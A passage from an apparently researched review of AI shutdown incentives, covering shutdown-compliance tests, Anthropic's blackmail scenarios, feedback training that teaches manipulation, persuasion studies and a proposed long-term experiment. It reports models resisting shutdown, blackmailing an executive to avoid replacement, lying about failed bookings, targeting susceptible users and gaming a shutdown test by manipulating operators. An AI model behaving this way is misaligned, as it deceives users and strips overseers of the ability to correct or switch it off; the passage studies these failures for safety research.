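| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% |

The off-switch game assumes that the robot observes the person's decision correctly. A model that can't tell who sent a request has less reason to treat it as evidence of what the person wants. Some of the failures without a signature check may therefore reflect reasonable doubt about who sent the request. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake shutdown requests in files that the models read during their work. The right response was to keep working, but Gemini stopped for 26 of 32 fake requests, Fable 5 for one and Qwen for none. A model can therefore have a low failure rate on genuine requests because it is ready to obey anyone.

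Doubt does not explain all the failures. In the developer sessions, 61% of failures came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine, although these made up less than 1% of all tests in those sessions. Some models wrote that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. In all three settings, models were most likely to stop when told in the request that the task had been cancelled. The coffee argument predicts this, since an agent gains nothing by continuing a cancelled task.

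Other language models found the developer sessions about as realistic as real use. When asked to judge whether a transcript came from a test, they gave the developer sessions an average score of 0.79 and real use 0.81, while the benchmark transcripts scored about 0.95 or more. But the tests record only how a model responds to one request it has already received, and Biyani and colleagues blocked the commands that models tried to run on the benchmarks.

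### Pressing a person to cancel a shutdown

A model that cannot ignore its off switch might still pressure the person who controls it. For Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), researchers had 16 models manage email at a fictional company. In the main version, each model had the goal of promoting American interests. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that day with a system that had the opposite goal. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of 100 runs, GPT-4.1 in 80%, GPT-4o in 15% and Llama 4 Maverick in none.

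In a second version, the model was given no goal and faced replacement by a model that shared its goals. Twelve of the 16 models still blackmailed the executive at least once, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 86% of runs. The coffee argument does not easily explain this, because the replacement would deliver the coffee just as well. Anthropic suspects the cause was a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the situation. No model blackmailed anyone when there was neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict of goals.

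An instruction not to use people's private affairs as leverage reduced Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found a much stronger effect, but they told the model to prioritize shutdown, whereas Anthropic prohibited certain harmful acts without telling the model to accept being replaced.

These rates do not estimate how often models blackmail people in ordinary use. The researchers revised the scenario repeatedly to make bad behaviour by two Claude models more likely, implied that honest appeals would fail, and put the affair and the shutdown close together in a short set of emails. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time. However, the artificial setting may not have inflated the rates. When Claude Opus 4 was asked to decide first whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real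 and 6.5% of those where it said it was a test. This comparison is suggestive at best, because what a model writes about its situation may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

Later training removed the behaviour from this test. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026), no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in it. A longer account of that work, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), reports that training a model on scenarios much like the test lowered its rate of bad behaviour there but did not improve its behaviour in other audits. A score of zero on the test may therefore not mean that a model behaves well elsewhere. Training on conversations in which the model advised people about their own ethical dilemmas improved its behaviour both on the test and in the other audits. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and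 colleagues (2026) searched for new failures in simulated settings and found several, including models that steered a human co-worker. They warn that the failure rates they report depend on how hard they searched.

Blackmail is a crude way to influence a shutdown request. The executive still wants to replace the model and gives in only because of its threat. In Carey and Everitt's terms, the model attacks his vigilance, since he no longer requests a shutdown that would leave him better off.

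### Training that rewards influence

An influence incentive matters in practice only if training finds a policy that exploits it. The first evidence came from simulated users. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues trained recommenders on users whose tastes drifted depending on what they saw. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement from them.

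They compared a recommender that considered only the next step with one that maximised long-term engagement. A third also maximised long-term engagement but got credit for content that users would have liked with their original tastes, and with the tastes they would have developed if they had seen random recommendations. The totals depend on whose tastes do the scoring:

| Tastes used for scoring | Next step only | Long-term | Long-term with extra credit |
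|---|---|---|---|
| Those users had at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those they started with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have developed under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The first row shows real-time reward, on which the long-term recommender did best. It moved nearly everyone's tastes to the same place, and judged by their original tastes, its recommendations had slightly negative value. The recommender that considered only the next step moved tastes in the same direction, but less. The theorem about long horizons predicts this pattern. However, the experimenters chose simulated users for whom influence would increase reward. The experiment therefore shows that training can find a policy that gains reward by changing users' tastes when one exists, but it provides little evidence about how often such a policy exists for real users.

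Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) did the same kind of experiment with language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to win approval from users simulated by another language model. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded, to agree with extreme political opinions, and to encourage harmful habits in users who wanted encouragement. In one setting, users who were undecided about a harmful act rated the model more highly afterwards if they went ahead, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. That setting comes closest to the theory, because the model got better ratings by changing what users did.

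Even when only 2% of the simulated users were open to this kind of influence, the model learned to recognise them and treated everyone else normally. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly did not detect the change. Adding safety training did little to prevent the change. Filtering out bad conversations often helped, but in the booking task it led the model to talk users out of the trip instead of lying about the booking.

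Williams and colleagues also trained models over horizons of up to ten steps and saw no clear increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two steps. The training was unstable, so this is weak evidence against the idea that longer horizons make influence worse. The experiments do show that harmful influence can arise without a long horizon, as in the clickbait example.

There is less evidence from real users. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes the development of a chatbot that was already in use. Its developers built models to predict whether a user would continue a conversation or give it a thumbs-up. They found these predictions unsuitable as a direct training reward and used them only to help rank possible answers. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so a chatbot could raise its score by flattering them. Real feedback can therefore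 reward pleasing people over helping them, but this evidence does not show whether the chatbot changed anyone's preferences.

### Whether AI systems can change minds

Training can reward influence only if some attempts at it succeed. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points compared with a chat about something else. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for them, moved it by 8.3.

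The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they can supply. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human-length messages sent at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. AI systems also influenced behaviour, raising more than three times as much money for a charity as professional canvassers did.

An AI system can also influence people without telling them that it is trying to. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) reports a trial with 233 people in which AI agents with hidden aims shifted people's decisions about purchases and personal conflicts, and their ratings of their options. Some effects outlast the conversation. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with an AI system made people less confident in their political views for up to 21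 days, but attempts to make them more confident failed.

The difference between open and covert persuasion matters a great deal for shutdown, because an assistant that openly argues against being switched off gives its user a chance to notice what it is doing. Sabour's trial suggests that an assistant could also succeed while hiding its aim, but the trial measured people's ratings after an interaction, whereas a wish to switch off an assistant may form over months of use. The finding about confidence suggests that weakening a user's doubts may be easier than strengthening her trust. This assumes that opinions about an assistant behave like political opinions, which may not be true.

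The incentive would remain even if the effect were small, because an assistant with a long job ahead can gain from a slight chance of keeping its user's trust. A small average effect could also mean that a few people changed their minds completely. Williams and colleagues' model learned to target such a minority.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests whether an AI system can, over time, change a person's wish to shut it down. The shutdown tests begin when the request arrives, and Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would get a perfect score on theirs. The blackmailed executive is fictional and his wish never changes, the users in the training experiments are simulated, and the persuasion studies concern policies, purchases and donations. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) also notes that most methods for training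 and evaluating language models treat users' preferences as fixed, although their goals can change considerably over months.

A hypothetical experiment could fill the gap. Volunteers use an assistant for everyday tasks for 13 weeks and can switch it off for good at any time. Half get a model that its developers trained to maximise users' ratings over the whole period. The other half get the same model trained to do each task well, with no credit for ratings or continued use. A further group uses a plain tool that does the same tasks without conversation, as a rough inaction baseline. Halfway through, the researchers introduce a small fault, such as misfiled receipts, for a random half of each group, so that some people have a good reason to stop.

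Every week, the researchers ask each volunteer in private whether she wants the assistant off and how much they would have to pay her to go without it for a week. The assistant never sees her answers. At the end, they show everyone a complete record of its faults and how it was trained, and ask again. They ask once more a month after switching it off. Comparing the model trained on ratings with the other one would then separate the possibilities that the theory distinguishes:

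| Difference between the two models | What the model trained on ratings has affected |
|---|---|
| It more often keeps running after a request | The switch |
| Fewer people ask it to stop, but as many privately want it off | The request |
| Fewer people want it off, until they see the record | Their beliefs |
| Fewer people want it off, even a month after seeing the record | Probably their preferences |

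The last row is qualified with "probably" because people may also have discounted the record, and the month without the assistant could change their preferences again. Giving some volunteers a model trained on ratings from a single week would test whether a longer horizon makes the influence stronger.

An assistant might also ignore a user's new wish because it has not noticed it. *HorizonBench* (2026) tested 25 leading models on months of simulated conversation in which events in a user's life changed her preferences, and all of them chose the outdated preference more often than chance errors would explain. Comparing the two versions of the assistant guards against this simpler explanation, because both would share the weakness and it would not by itself produce a difference between them.

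The experiment would have to be large. If 30% of people would want the ordinary assistant off by the end, and 25% would want the model trained on ratings off, a study would need about 1,250 people in each of the two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To have the same chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 29%, it would need about 33,000 in each. Williams and colleagues say that training on real users' feedback in repeated rounds would be expensive and could raise ethical problems. In an experiment that deliberately rewards influence over people, researchers would need to get participants' informed consent without telling them which assistant they had.

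Researchers could begin with simulated users. The *HorizonBench* project also tracked how 160 real people's preferences changed over 13 weeks, and these data could make the simulations more realistic. Experiments with simulated users could show whether an assistant learns during training to make users content to leave it on. They would not establish whether this would work on people, because simulated users change their minds only in the ways the simulation allows.
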